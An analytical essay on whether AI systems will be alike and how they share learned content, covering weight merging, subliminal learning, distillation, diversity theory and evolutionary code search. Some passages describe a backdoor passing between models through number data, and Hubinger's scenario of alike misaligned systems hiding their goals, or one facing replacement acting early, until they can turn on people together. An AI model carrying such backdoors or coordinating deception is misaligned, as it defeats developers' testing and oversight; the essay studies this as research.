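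Yudkowsky's argument about trade began with AI as it was at the time. A programmer writing a chess program could get databases of past games, but could not buy learned content and plug it in. He blamed the variety of architectures, though he thought sharing would be hard even between two AIs running identical code. If each saw an apple for the first time and formed its own concept of it, their later thoughts about apples would in effect be in different languages. They could start to build a common language by looking at the same apple, but with different architectures even this would take immense work. Cheap computing made trade even less attractive, since each AI could learn from the raw data itself.

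He expected the same barriers to block trade in code improvements. AIs might sell one another a major abstract insight, such as a new general algorithm, but only if the buyers understood AI well enough to use it. By then, he thought, a takeoff should already have started somewhere. An AI's improvements, and the further gains built on them, would therefore tend to stay inside it. He made an exception for similar agents that designers deliberately built to trade within their "code-clade", a family with common code. He also thought superintelligences would probably overcome the translation problem eventually.

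Hanson replied three days later, in *Shared AI Wins*, that Yudkowsky was mistaking a young technology for a mature one. New technologies start out in many forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then converge on a few standards. Academic researchers neglect compatibility because they get more credit for papers than for working systems, while commercial software developers try much harder to match standards. Groups that share standards can pool their improvements, so they usually beat loners who start from scratch. Hanson also thought an AI would need a vast stock of content, much of it inherited from people. He saw promise in Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a database by hand.

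In a later post, *Wrapping Up*, Hanson identified the main sticking point as whether progress would be local. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and most developers use common architectures, the whole sector might grow very quickly without any one project pulling far ahead. For one project to do so, architecture would have to matter a great deal. Even twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by only about a million (2²⁰), which Hanson considered nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky answered that the AIs as a group could still outrun humanity even if none of them outran the others.

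The two men both thought that a common architecture would make learned content easier to trade. They disagreed more about whether homogeneous pools would exist than about how such pools would behave.

A blogger who scored the debate in 2023 called Hanson the clear winner on sharing. AI developers had converged on neural networks, and largely on the transformer. They routinely reused one network's learned representations in another, and a better transformer could help with speech, images and text alike. (He gave Yudkowsky the point on Cyc, which today's leading systems don't use.)

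Several readers disagreed. One thought that two language models could exchange almost nothing except by training on each other's outputs. Another pointed out that developers mostly retrain their systems and throw the old ones away, which is closer to what Yudkowsky would have predicted. Others replied with examples of researchers combining the weights of separate language models. The first reader objected that those models had to share a starting point and early training, which most large language models do not. Someone also suggested that developers had little reason to combine two language models anyway, since both had learned from much the same text. If so, models with similar designs can share components more easily but gain less from doing so when they have also learned similar content.

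### Merging weights

Merging comes closest to the direct trade in learned content that the two men were arguing about. A developer takes a base model with weights θ₀ and makes two specialists from it, with weights θ₁ and θ₂. The merged model is:

θ = θ₀ + a(θ₁ − θ₀) + b(θ₂ − θ₀)

Each bracket is what one specialist learned in its further training from the base model, and a and b control how much of each to keep. Setting both to ½ averages the two specialists. The merge needs no further training, though the two sets of changes can interfere with each other.

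Merging models usually fails without a common base, as a small example shows. Suppose a network must compute 3A + B from two inputs, A and B. In one trained copy, unit 1 detects A and has an output weight of 3, while unit 2 detects B and has an output weight of 1. In a separately trained copy, the two units have swapped roles. Both copies give the right answer. But if their weights are averaged, each unit responds to half of A plus half of B and has an output weight of 2, so the merged network computes 2A + 2B. Specialists fine-tuned from one base mostly avoid this problem because their units start in the same roles.

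Separately trained networks can thus have incompatible weights even when they share an architecture, much as Yudkowsky's apple example suggests. Models made from one base fit his exception because they are a kind of code-clade, although their developers did not have to design a special language for them.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered a stranger form of sharing, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often answers "cat".

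Cloud and colleagues explained this by the common starting point of teacher and student. In a simplified version of the argument, the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. With a squared-error loss, one training step toward the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this move and the teacher's own change is:

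Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, even if the inputs have nothing to do with cats. This result is not guaranteed for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different. The argument covers only small steps, and it does not guarantee that the student picks up enough of the change to alter its behavior.

The advantage of a shared base can be large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used a cat-loving version of Alibaba's Qwen model to generate a million number sequences, then trained two student models on them. The student made from the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The student made from Meta's Llama model did so in only a few percent, up from none before training.

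Tang, Anand and Paulo worked out which parts of "the same model" matter for transfer in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, including versions of Pythia that differ only in their initial random weights or training data order. The table below counts a run as a clear transfer if the student gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column shows the median gain in those runs, in percentage points.

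| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer did not strictly require any one shared property, but it was far stronger between models that had nearly everything in common. Models that started from the same random numbers but trained on the same data in a different order were still more compatible than models that started from different random numbers. The estimates for Pythia are generous, because the strongest transfers between its different versions often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

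Tang and colleagues also tested what carries the trait by replacing the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, the new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, but in OLMo they produced only 5% to 36%. How a trait gets into the data seems to vary from model to model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a related result for steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that push it toward a trait. These vectors helped a model predict trait-biased text most reliably when the same model had written it.

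The effect is not just a by-product of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Nief and colleagues argue that it is, and call it fragile. In their experiments, transfer peaked at intermediate values of the add-on's "rank", which limits how many directions it can change the model in, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues attribute the peak to poorly chosen learning rates. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank, and with enough data even students whose weights were all trained acquired the trait.

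A trait that spreads to every model in a family may still show up only in some settings. In experiments by Nief and colleagues, one student model named the wolf in about 50% of its answers when the opening instructions matched those it had trained with, but in only 13% when the researchers removed those instructions.

Useful skills can spread this way as well as odd preferences. Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment with a teacher that had been trained to count letters, which raised its accuracy on test questions from 10% to 93%. Students trained only on the teacher's answers to ordinary requests, none of them counting questions, also became better at counting.

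### Content that crosses between families

Models need much less in common to share improvements through text than through weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. By 2023, hobbyists were improving versions of Llama with text generated by GPT-4. The student model must be able to learn from the text, but its weights don't have to be arranged like the other model's.

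Hidden preferences can cross between families in text too, probably because ordinary words carry them. In experiments on what Andrew Draganov and colleagues call phantom transfer, a teacher that is fond of Catholicism, for example, answers everyday requests, and a filter removes answers that reveal the preference. Students from other model families still acquire it. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the remaining answers contained a suggestive word such as "grace" or "reverence". A different AI judge rejected about half of a sample of the answers with such words, but only 2% of the others. When Feng and colleagues rebuilt the data with that judge as the filter, students with the smallest add-ons named Catholicism about half as often. So at least part of the preference passed through meaning, which different models share, rather than through a private code.

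A richer kind of distillation gives the student the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, not just the word the teacher produced. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and learn from the teacher's probabilities at each position. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, including between two generations of Qwen. In 13 of the 30, the transfer was stronger than from a teacher built on the same model as the student.

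This method depends on a shared vocabulary, because the student can match probabilities only for word pieces that both models use. Most of the trait also seems to pass through the shared vocabulary. In one test, the researchers kept only the teacher's ten most likely next word pieces and left out animal names. Almost none of the preference then passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one, but some still passed between copies of the same model.

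Compatibility can also be one-way. The smallest Pythia model in these experiments passed its preference to every larger version up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. A pool could therefore contain members that are good sources of improvements but poor recipients.

Developers can also connect models through their internal states, the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer. They commonly join an image model to a language model by training a small connector that translates the image model's states into a form the language model can use. Copies of one model need no connector, but ten different models would need 90 to translate directly in both directions between every pair. Hanson's case for standards applies here, since a common format would reduce the number to 20, with one connector into the format and one out of it for each model.

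| What the sender passes on | What the receiver needs |
|---|---|
| Changes to weights | The same base model |
| A trait hidden in lists of numbers | Nothing strictly, but transfer is usually weak without the same base |
| Next-word probabilities | A vocabulary that largely matches |
| Internal states | The same model, or a connector trained for the purpose |
| Papers, worked answers and other text | The ability to read and learn from them |
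| Programs and tools | Software that can run them |

On this evidence, Yudkowsky was right that separately trained systems do not store what they learn in a common format. He was wrong to expect that this would keep improvements local, because so much can travel as text and code, and because developers converged as Hanson predicted. (Hanson was wrong about how AIs would get their content. They learned it from enormous amounts of human writing, with very little entered by hand.)

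A homogeneous pool therefore has its greatest advantage in recursive self-improvement when the improvement is a learned skill. A better training algorithm can reach any laboratory as a few pages of text, although each family needs its own training run to benefit. A skill that exists only in a model's weights can transfer directly to related models, while other families need to distill it or learn it again. In the 1,000-system example, adapting a tool thus takes little work, while adapting a skill may take a great deal.

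### Faults spread by the same routes

If the better memory method has a hidden flaw that makes each system lose 2 units in rare conditions, the single family has 1,000 flawed systems instead of 100. Developers can distribute a repair as quickly as they distributed the method, but only after someone notices the flaw.

Diversity changes how such failures are distributed more than the average number of systems affected. Suppose each family tests a flawed update before adopting it, with a 10% chance of missing the flaw. On average, 100 of the 1,000 systems adopt the flaw whether there is one family or ten. With one family, there is a 10% chance that every system adopts it. With ten families whose tests fail independently, that chance falls to one in ten billion. The chance that at least one family adopts the flaw rises to 65%, so small failures are much more common, but engineers can compare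 the faulty families with the unaffected ones. If all ten families use the same test, they lose most of this protection, even if their weights have nothing in common.

Subliminal learning makes testing harder because a fault can pass through data that looks clean. Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off. Their teacher model answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Student models trained on its next-word probabilities for lists of numbers acquired the same behavior. They almost never answered in French without the trigger, so a test without women's names would probably have missed the backdoor.

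Common ways of adapting a shared base can make a teacher's traits more likely to pass to a student. Developers often limit how far fine-tuning can move a model, partly to stop it from changing in unexpected ways. But after training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest LoRA add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights retrained did so only 3% of the time. Feng and colleagues suggest that such limits favor simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler way to match its numbers than learning their pattern in detail. The backdoor passed most strongly at LoRA ranks 3 to 8 rather than at the lowest rank, perhaps because it needed more than one or two directions of change.

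### Will advanced AI systems be alike?

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems will probably be very similar to one another, a scenario he called a homogeneous takeoff. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so its owner will deploy many copies and adapt them to different jobs. Most other organizations will buy or license the system instead of training a rival. Those that compete will copy an approach that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Once AI systems help build their successors, they are likely to pass on their own properties. Less cautious developers will eventually be able to afford such training too, but Hubinger expected their systems to be too far behind by then to matter much.

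He was mainly concerned with alignment, meaning whether a system pursues the goals its developers intend. If the systems are alike, either nearly all of them will be aligned or nearly none will. Misaligned systems could coordinate easily, and they might all behave well until they could successfully turn on people together. Developers would then get no early warning from a single failure. So the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether the first advanced system was aligned.

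One critic objected that people should always specify in what respect the systems are homogeneous. He expected them to have similar algorithms but very different fine-tuning, and thought alignment might depend heavily on the fine-tuning. Hubinger answered that once a model is general enough to do every task, fine-tuning mostly directs it to one of them and does not change what it is trying to do. The experiments above partly support the critic, since modest fine-tuning can install a preference or a backdoor. But a preference for cats is a much smaller change than a change in a model's basic goals, and the same experiments show how easily related models can come to share a trait.

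The critic also doubted that similarity would prevent conflict. Humans are built much alike and still fail to cooperate, and even identical systems can come into conflict if each wants something for itself or its owner. He didn't think similar systems would all manage to hide their misalignment, either. An incompetent one might get caught, and one about to be replaced might act early because it had nothing to lose. Hubinger replied that a coordinated group would be less likely to bungle an attempt, and that a system would have less reason to fear replacement by one with similar goals.

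Another reader supported Hubinger with the history of aircraft. In the First World War, nearly all the fighters on both sides were biplanes with cloth-covered frames. By the Second, they were metal monoplanes. Rivals kept copying whatever worked, so each generation looked much the same everywhere even as the designs changed completely. A different reader offered the Manhattan Project as a counterexample. It developed two very different atomic bombs at once because nobody knew which design would work better, and both worked.

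## When a varied group searches better than a uniform one

A developer with a hard problem and several AI models can use the best model for every attempt, or give some attempts to weaker models that may fail for different reasons.

A pool that uses only one model may never find certain solutions, however many attempts its members make. Whether it is worth adding different models to reduce that risk depends mostly on how many attempts the developer can run.

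### Five model families and one problem

In an example with invented figures, a developer has five model families, each made up of copies of one separately trained model. Each family has a 30% chance of a blind spot on any given problem, independently of the others. Without a blind spot, the best family solves the problem in 10% of its attempts and each of the other four in 5%. A reliable test identifies correct answers, so one success is enough. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

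The best family is able to solve the problem with probability 0.7, and it then misses k times in a row with probability 0.9^k. Its pass@k is therefore:

0.7 × (1 − 0.9^k)

Now suppose the developer gives each of the five families m attempts. A family fails if it has a blind spot, or if it has none but misses every time. The pool fails only if all five families fail, and these chances multiply because they are independent. The mixed pool's chance of success is:

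1 − (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9^m) × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95^m)^4

With five attempts, the best family alone succeeds with probability 0.29. One attempt per family succeeds with probability only 0.19, because four of the five attempts go to weaker models. With 100 attempts, the best family alone can't exceed 0.70, while 20 attempts per family succeed with probability 0.96. The last two columns of the table below show the results if the families share blind spots.

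| Total attempts | Best family alone | Five families, independent blind spots | Five families, half shared | Five families, fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

With independent blind spots, an even split across families catches up with the best family alone at about 26 attempts. But the developer can also switch families partway through, because each failure is evidence of a blind spot. After 14 failures, the chance that the best family can solve the problem at all has dropped from 70% to 35%, so its next attempt has about a 3.5% chance of success. A first attempt by any other family has the same chance (70% of 5%), so it makes sense to start trying the others. With a budget of 26, giving 14 attempts to the best family and three to each of the others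 succeeds with probability 0.70, compared with about 0.66 for an even split and 0.65 for the best family alone.

A harder problem can favor either pool, depending on what makes it hard. If every family's success rate without a blind spot is halved, the mixed pool needs about 52 attempts to catch up. If the chance of a blind spot instead doubles to 60%, it needs only about 18. The mixed pool also takes longer to catch up when the gap in quality is wider, needing about 73 attempts if the four weaker families succeed in 1% of attempts instead of 5%.

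The benefit of mixing depends on how much the families' blind spots overlap. If all five families have exactly the same blind spots, the mixed pool's chance becomes 0.7 × (1 − 0.9^m × 0.95^(4m)). Mixing then only does harm, because the pool has the same ceiling as the best family and approaches it more slowly. If half of each family's 30% chance of being blind is shared, there is a 15% chance that all five are blind together. Otherwise each is blind independently with probability 17.6%, which keeps each family's total at 30%. The ceiling is then 0.85, and the mixed pool overtakes the best family at about 33 attempts.

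In a recursive loop, a blind spot that hides a breakthrough also costs the uniform pool every improvement that would have followed.

### A theorem that diversity beats ability

The five families never work together, so using all of them has a portfolio effect, like buying different lottery tickets. Page argues in *Making the Difference* that diversity helps problem solvers in another way, because tools can achieve more in combination than separately.

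Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, turned this idea into a theorem. A problem is a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value V(x), and a single best solution, x*. A problem solver is a rule φ that starts at any solution x and stops at φ(x). The theorem assumes that:

- A solver never makes things worse, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x), and running it again from where it stopped changes nothing, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
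- Every solver has some starting point from which it fails to reach x*.
- At every solution except x*, at least one solver in the pool moves.
- One solver is the best, meaning that it has the highest average result over all starting points.

Solvers take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. The pool has a fixed number of solver types, with unlimited copies of each. By the theorem, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N₁ no larger than N, such that N₁ solvers drawn at random together outperform the N₁ individually best solvers from N random draws.

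In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson explains the proof with a die. Suppose there are six types of solver, one for each face. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six types, and a group with all six always reaches the best solution, x*, because wherever one member is stuck, another can move. Suppose instead that the die is thrown 10,000 times and only the best fifty solvers are kept. They will almost certainly all be copies of the best type, and fifty copies do no better than one, which sometimes gets stuck.

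Thompson had two main objections to the theorem. The first is that it is false as stated, because two solutions may have equal values. Suppose designs b and c both score 2 and the best design, d, scores 3. If one solver always moves from b to c and another always moves from c to b, someone can always move, but the group never reaches d. Ruling out ties repairs the proof. The second objection is that the repaired theorem is trivial, because it assumes that the whole pool always succeeds and that the best solver alone sometimes fails, then concludes that the whole pool does better. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) likewise calls the probability theory unnecessary and offers a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity.

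Thompson also objected that nobody can hire fifty copies of a job applicant. Developers can make fifty copies of an AI model, so the theorem suits AI systems better than it suits employees. But extra copies of a language model do help, because chance makes each attempt different. The theorem resembles the five-family example only after so many attempts that further copies of one model no longer help. At that point, its third assumption rules out a blind spot shared by every family, but a developer would need to find out whether there is one.

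### What counts as diversity?

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which Thompson reproduced, in which ten agents chosen at random did better together than the ten best. The agents search a circle of 2,000 positions, each with a value. Each agent is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, which gives 6,840 possible agents. Agent [12, 4, 13], for instance, checks the position 12 places ahead, then 4, then 13, and moves whenever it finds a higher value.

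Thompson attributed the success of Hong and Page's random groups to randomness, which often improves algorithms. She built groups with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, and every one did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* dismisses Thompson's mathematical objections as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but finds value in her point about randomness. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Singer argues that diversity explains the varied group's advantage and that the debate needs a clearer account of how to measure diversity.

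Singer has a good case, judging by the agents that Thompson lists. Hong and Page's measure compares step lengths position by position, so it treats [10, 6, 17] and [17, 10, 6] as completely different, though they contain the same three steps. The ten best agents in Thompson's list use only ten of the 20 possible step lengths, while her sample of ten random agents uses 19. If the values are random, a position has a 1/11 chance of beating all ten positions that the best agents' steps can reach, so the best agents as a group should get stuck at about 182 positions. The random group can try more moves, which lowers the chance to 1/20 and the number of sticking points to about 100.

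Even so, the simulation is weak evidence for the theorem, because both groups can get stuck on a solution that isn't the best one, which violates the theorem's third assumption. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models provide no reliable evidence of when it does.

### Networks that spread ideas quickly or slowly

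A group that starts out varied can lose its variety when members copy one another. Researchers study this by changing who can see whose work. A discovery reaches everyone in fewer steps in an efficient network than in an inefficient one.

In 2007, Lazer and Friedman simulated agents searching a landscape with many peaks and copying better solutions from their contacts. Networks that spread solutions quickly did better early, but slower networks did better in the long run. Lazer and Friedman concluded that fast communication reduces the variety of solutions, which eventually lowers performance. However, they measured performance by the agents' average score. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) notes that Lazer and Friedman found no significant difference between the networks in the chance of finding the best solution.

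Mason and Watts tested the idea on people and found the opposite. Their 2012 paper, *Collaborative learning in networks*, reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 spent 15 rounds looking for high scores on a hidden two-dimensional map. Each player could see the choices and scores of three others. The experiments compared eight networks, in which the average distance between two players ranged from 2.2 to 3.9 steps. Groups in the more efficient networks, where that distance was shorter, scored higher, even on a map that should have favored the inefficient ones.

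A later reanalysis of 232 of these games found that each extra step of average distance lowered the score by about 4.7 points. The evidence looks weaker when the games are averaged by network, which leaves only eight data points. A slope at least that steep would then arise by chance about 8% of the time.

In *Network Structure Improves Collective Learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which data scientists built statistical models. Groups in inefficient networks did better in every trial, on both their average and best solutions. Participants only adopted better solutions, so they rarely had a reason to leave a local optimum.

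### Two paths that had to meet

Derex and Boyd (2016) report evidence in favor of separation in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. They asked groups of six to develop a remedy for a virus and gave each person 72 trials. Players started with six ingredients and mixed three at a time, for 56 possible mixtures. One mixture unlocked a new ingredient, A1, and another unlocked B1. Good mixtures using A1 led to A2 and then A3, and the B path worked the same way. To go further, players needed both A3 and B3.

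In fully connected groups, each player saw the other five players' remedies after every trial. The other groups worked as three pairs, and from trial 36 onward a player occasionally visited another pair. Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* reports a total of 144 students, which makes 12 groups of each type.

| | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| Found A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
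| Found B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Found both | 0% | 58.3% |

Seven partly connected groups found both ingredients, and no fully connected group did. If connection made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in 200 experiments. The fully connected groups led early on, but on average they produced their best remedy after only 35 trials. Players usually adopted a new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so the whole group soon followed one path. By then, trying the other path would have lowered a player's score for a while.

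Separation didn't always work. In three of the partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path, so their visits brought nothing new. In two other failed groups, the pairs started on different paths, but the pairs with weaker remedies abandoned theirs after seeing a better remedy.

Derex and Boyd also made learning from others effortless in their experiment. They expect small, isolated groups outside the laboratory to lose more knowledge and innovate more slowly, so an intermediate amount of contact is probably best.

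### Why the experiments disagree

Task difficulty explains part of the conflict. Fast communication gets everyone to the top sooner when a problem has a single peak, but when there are many peaks, copying can gather the whole group on a poor one. *Learning along with others* (2013) reports that as good solutions become harder to find, networks that preserve local neighborhoods perform best. *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2017) finds in simulations that diversity and social learning help only when problems are hard enough.

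But Mason and Watts also used a map with several peaks, so the number of peaks alone can't explain when variety helps. Derex and Boyd point to a more useful difference, which is how players could reach new solutions. On Mason and Watts's map, a player could jump anywhere at any time, so a group that had gathered on one peak could still find a higher one with a single lucky guess. In the remedy task, nobody could reach A4 without having developed both A3 and B3. Variety is therefore most valuable when it is hard to rebuild. In AI research, tuning a learning rate is more like the map, since an agent can try any value next. Combining two training methods that each need months of work first is more like the remedy task.

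How members learn from one another also affects how well a group searches. Barkoczi and Galesic compared ten networks in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016). Efficient networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts, while inefficient networks did better when agents copied the best performer. A pool of AI systems that copies its best recipe to every member is copying the best performer over the most efficient network possible.

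*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) separates copying from collaboration. Each of its 16 simulated agents has one of 100 skills, which reveals some moves that other agents can't see. An agent that collaborates stays where it is and asks its contacts what moves they can see from there. An agent that copies goes to its best contact's position if that is better than anything it can see. When agents only copied, a line in which each one knew only its immediate neighbors beat a fully connected group, but the fully connected group won when they only collaborated.

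On a rugged landscape, fully connected agents who only copied found a worse best solution than agents working alone. Copying did raise the average, because it brought the weaker agents up. For a pool of AI systems, the best solution usually matters more, since developers can copy it to every system at the end of the search. Akçakır and colleagues similarly recommend that people collaborate first and copy later.

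The kind of variety matters too. *Facts and Figuring* (2014) describes an experiment in which people solved a mystery like those in the board game Clue. Tightly clustered networks performed best. Their members gathered facts that overlapped less but proposed fewer distinct theories, so communication can increase one kind of variety while reducing another.

### Variety that lasts long enough

Some philosophers of science have studied this question through historical cases, such as research on stomach ulcers. For decades, doctors disagreed over whether excess acid or bacteria caused ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on them nearly stopped. Decades later, the few researchers who had continued showed that bacteria were responsible.

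In an invented example, a new method succeeds 60% of the time and the old one 50%, but nobody knows the new method's rate. Ten laboratories will drop the new method if it succeeds in fewer than half of its trials. If one laboratory runs five trials and everyone acts on the result, all ten have a 32% chance of dropping the better method. If each laboratory runs its own five trials before they pool the results, the chance falls to about 6%. But if they never share results, on average about three of the ten will keep the worse method.

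*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) uses a formal model to study how a scientific community can pursue competing theories long enough to avoid discarding a good one early, but still settle on the best one eventually. Zollman found that the community can maintain this variety either by limiting the information that scientists receive or by having them start with extreme beliefs that take a lot of evidence to change. Combining the two methods is worse than using either alone, because the scientists never agree.

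For AI systems, delayed sharing is the easier method to control. A developer can let several groups of agents work separately for a set number of rounds and then compare results, though choosing the number of rounds is harder. Wu and O'Connor (2023) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the mechanisms that preserve alternatives can also delay agreement on theories that work. Other philosophers have found that Zollman's case for less communication holds only under some conditions, and they consider it poor general advice.

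### Sixteen copies of one language model

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated the Mason–Watts game with 16 AI agents, all copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on the same eight networks and 60 new maps at three levels of difficulty. Each type of agent played 480 games. In 7,677 of 7,680 opening moves, the model picked the exact center of the map.

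Because all sixteen copies tried the same position in the first round, they learned no more from that round than one copy would have. On the hardest maps, only about 5% of positions scored 80 or more. Sixteen random positions would have a 56% chance of including at least one of these (1 − 0.95¹⁶), compared with about 5% for a single random position.

He and colleagues then added a sentence to the opening instructions telling each agent to choose its first position at random. Average scores over the game rose by 9.4 points. The share of games in which at least one agent scored 99 or more rose from 25–54% to 62–76%, depending on the difficulty. With random starts, the agents also did better in efficient networks, as people had. But the most and least efficient networks differed by less than 3 points, and inefficient networks gained no advantage on harder maps.

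The agents copied more than people did, but their copying was less closely tied to success. With random starts, 86% of the agents' later choices were within three squares of a neighbor's previous choice, compared with 54% for people. By the last round, the agents were two or three squares apart on average, while people were still about ten squares apart.

He and colleagues also tested two statistical search programs, which estimate the whole map from the points seen so far and weigh promising areas against uncertain ones. Groups of 16 identical programs, started at different points, reached 99 in 91–99% of games. So a uniform pool can search well if its members have a good search rule and start in different places. The study used one language model with one basic set of instructions, so other models may not all rush to the center. Its map also lets agents jump anywhere, so it can't show whether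 a uniform pool would get stuck on one path as Derex and Boyd's groups did.

### Will breakthroughs come from many AIs or one?

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that deep intellectual breakthroughs will come from diverse groups of AI agents, and not from a single superintelligent one. They expect three benefits from diversity:

- Different agents explore more of the possible solutions, and one can continue where another is stuck.
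- A diverse group keeps rival hypotheses alive for longer, as in the ulcer case.
- Some agents can stay close to the evidence while others pursue long shots, whereas a single researcher finds it hard to do both.

Singer and Garzino Demo count both the randomness in a model's outputs and different roles as sources of variety. For example, one copy can reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. They think the deepest variety comes from different training data or architectures, which are more likely to produce different errors. They don't count a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each piece of text to specialized parts of one network, as a varied group. Its developers train all the parts together toward one objective, so they expect the parts to share blind spots. They also don't think it's enough for a model to criticize its own work, because the critic has the same gaps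 in its training.

Singer and Garzino Demo offer no experiment of their own, and their evidence is weaker than their conclusion. They base the first benefit on Hong and Page's theorem, which assumes that some member can always make progress. They base the second on Lazer and Friedman and on Zollman, but don't discuss Mason and Watts's opposite result. Their historical cases, such as the discovery of DNA's structure, show that successful fields pursued several approaches at once, but not what the same effort would have achieved if everyone had pursued one approach.

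They say that copies with different roles can bring the benefits of diversity without a second model. This also fits poorly with their criticism of self-critique. If a model's internal critic shares its blind spots, the same model playing an economist or a political theorist probably shares many of them too. In the five-family example, roles might help a model succeed more often on problems it can already solve, but they would raise the 0.70 ceiling only if they let it solve problems it otherwise never would.

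The third benefit may require many agents but not different models. A person may struggle to be both cautious and bold, but a developer can instruct some copies of a model to take risks and others to check the risk-takers' work.

Singer and Garzino Demo also expect AI groups to avoid most of the problems that diversity causes in human groups, such as personal friction and slow coordination. Some extra work would remain, such as training each additional model family and passing learned skills between families. A mixed pool also uses some of its attempts on weaker models, which is a poor use of a small budget.

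Their advice about organization is better supported than their case for using different models. They recommend research communities in which separate groups of agents pursue their own ideas and exchange finished results, so that a cautious manager can't stop a risky project early. Derex and Boyd's pairs worked similarly. But the people in those pairs were the same kind of students as those in the fully connected groups, and were not chosen for being different. Separation itself produced the variety, which suggests that developers could get some of this benefit by keeping copies of a single model apart for a while.

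## AI systems that evolve programs and their own code

A language model can supply the variation in an evolutionary search by rewriting programs. A computer scores the new versions, and the better ones become starting points for more rewriting. These searches are easier to compare fairly than groups of people because a researcher can count every rewrite and change one part of the process at a time.

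Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, established the approach of evolving programs when it found new mathematical constructions. The company followed it in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, which can edit code in any programming language.

### One cycle, step by step

A person supplies the instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that turns any program into a score, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. The system then repeats four steps:

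1. It picks one or more parents from its archive, a store of earlier programs. High scorers usually have a better chance.
2. A language model reads the parents and writes a changed version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. A rule decides whether the new program enters the archive and whether an old one has to leave.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the model to mutation and the evaluator to natural selection. A standard test is circle packing, in which a program must fit 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The evaluator only needs to check for overlaps and add up the radii. Gideoni, Risi and Gal report in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) that AlphaEvolve reached a total of about 2.636.

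Evolution can beat asking the model for a new program many times, because the archive keeps partial progress. Suppose a program needs two improvements, and the second is useful only after the first. The model has a 1 in 20 chance of getting each one right. A program written from scratch needs both at once, which happens on average once in 400 attempts. Greedy search always rewrites the best program so far, one change at a time. An archive search gives a new program half of the rewrites if it is the best so far, and a tenth if it scores below its parent. The table shows the average number of attempts each method needs.

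| | Both changes raise the score | First change lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 400 | 400 |
| Greedy rewriting | 40 | Never succeeds |
| Archive search | 60 | 220 |

Greedy search is fastest when every step improves the program, and the archive is worth the extra attempts when reaching a better program requires going through a worse one first. If a better model gets each improvement right half the time, writing from scratch and greedy rewriting both take four attempts on average, so there is little reason to evolve programs until the problems get harder.

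### How to keep an archive varied

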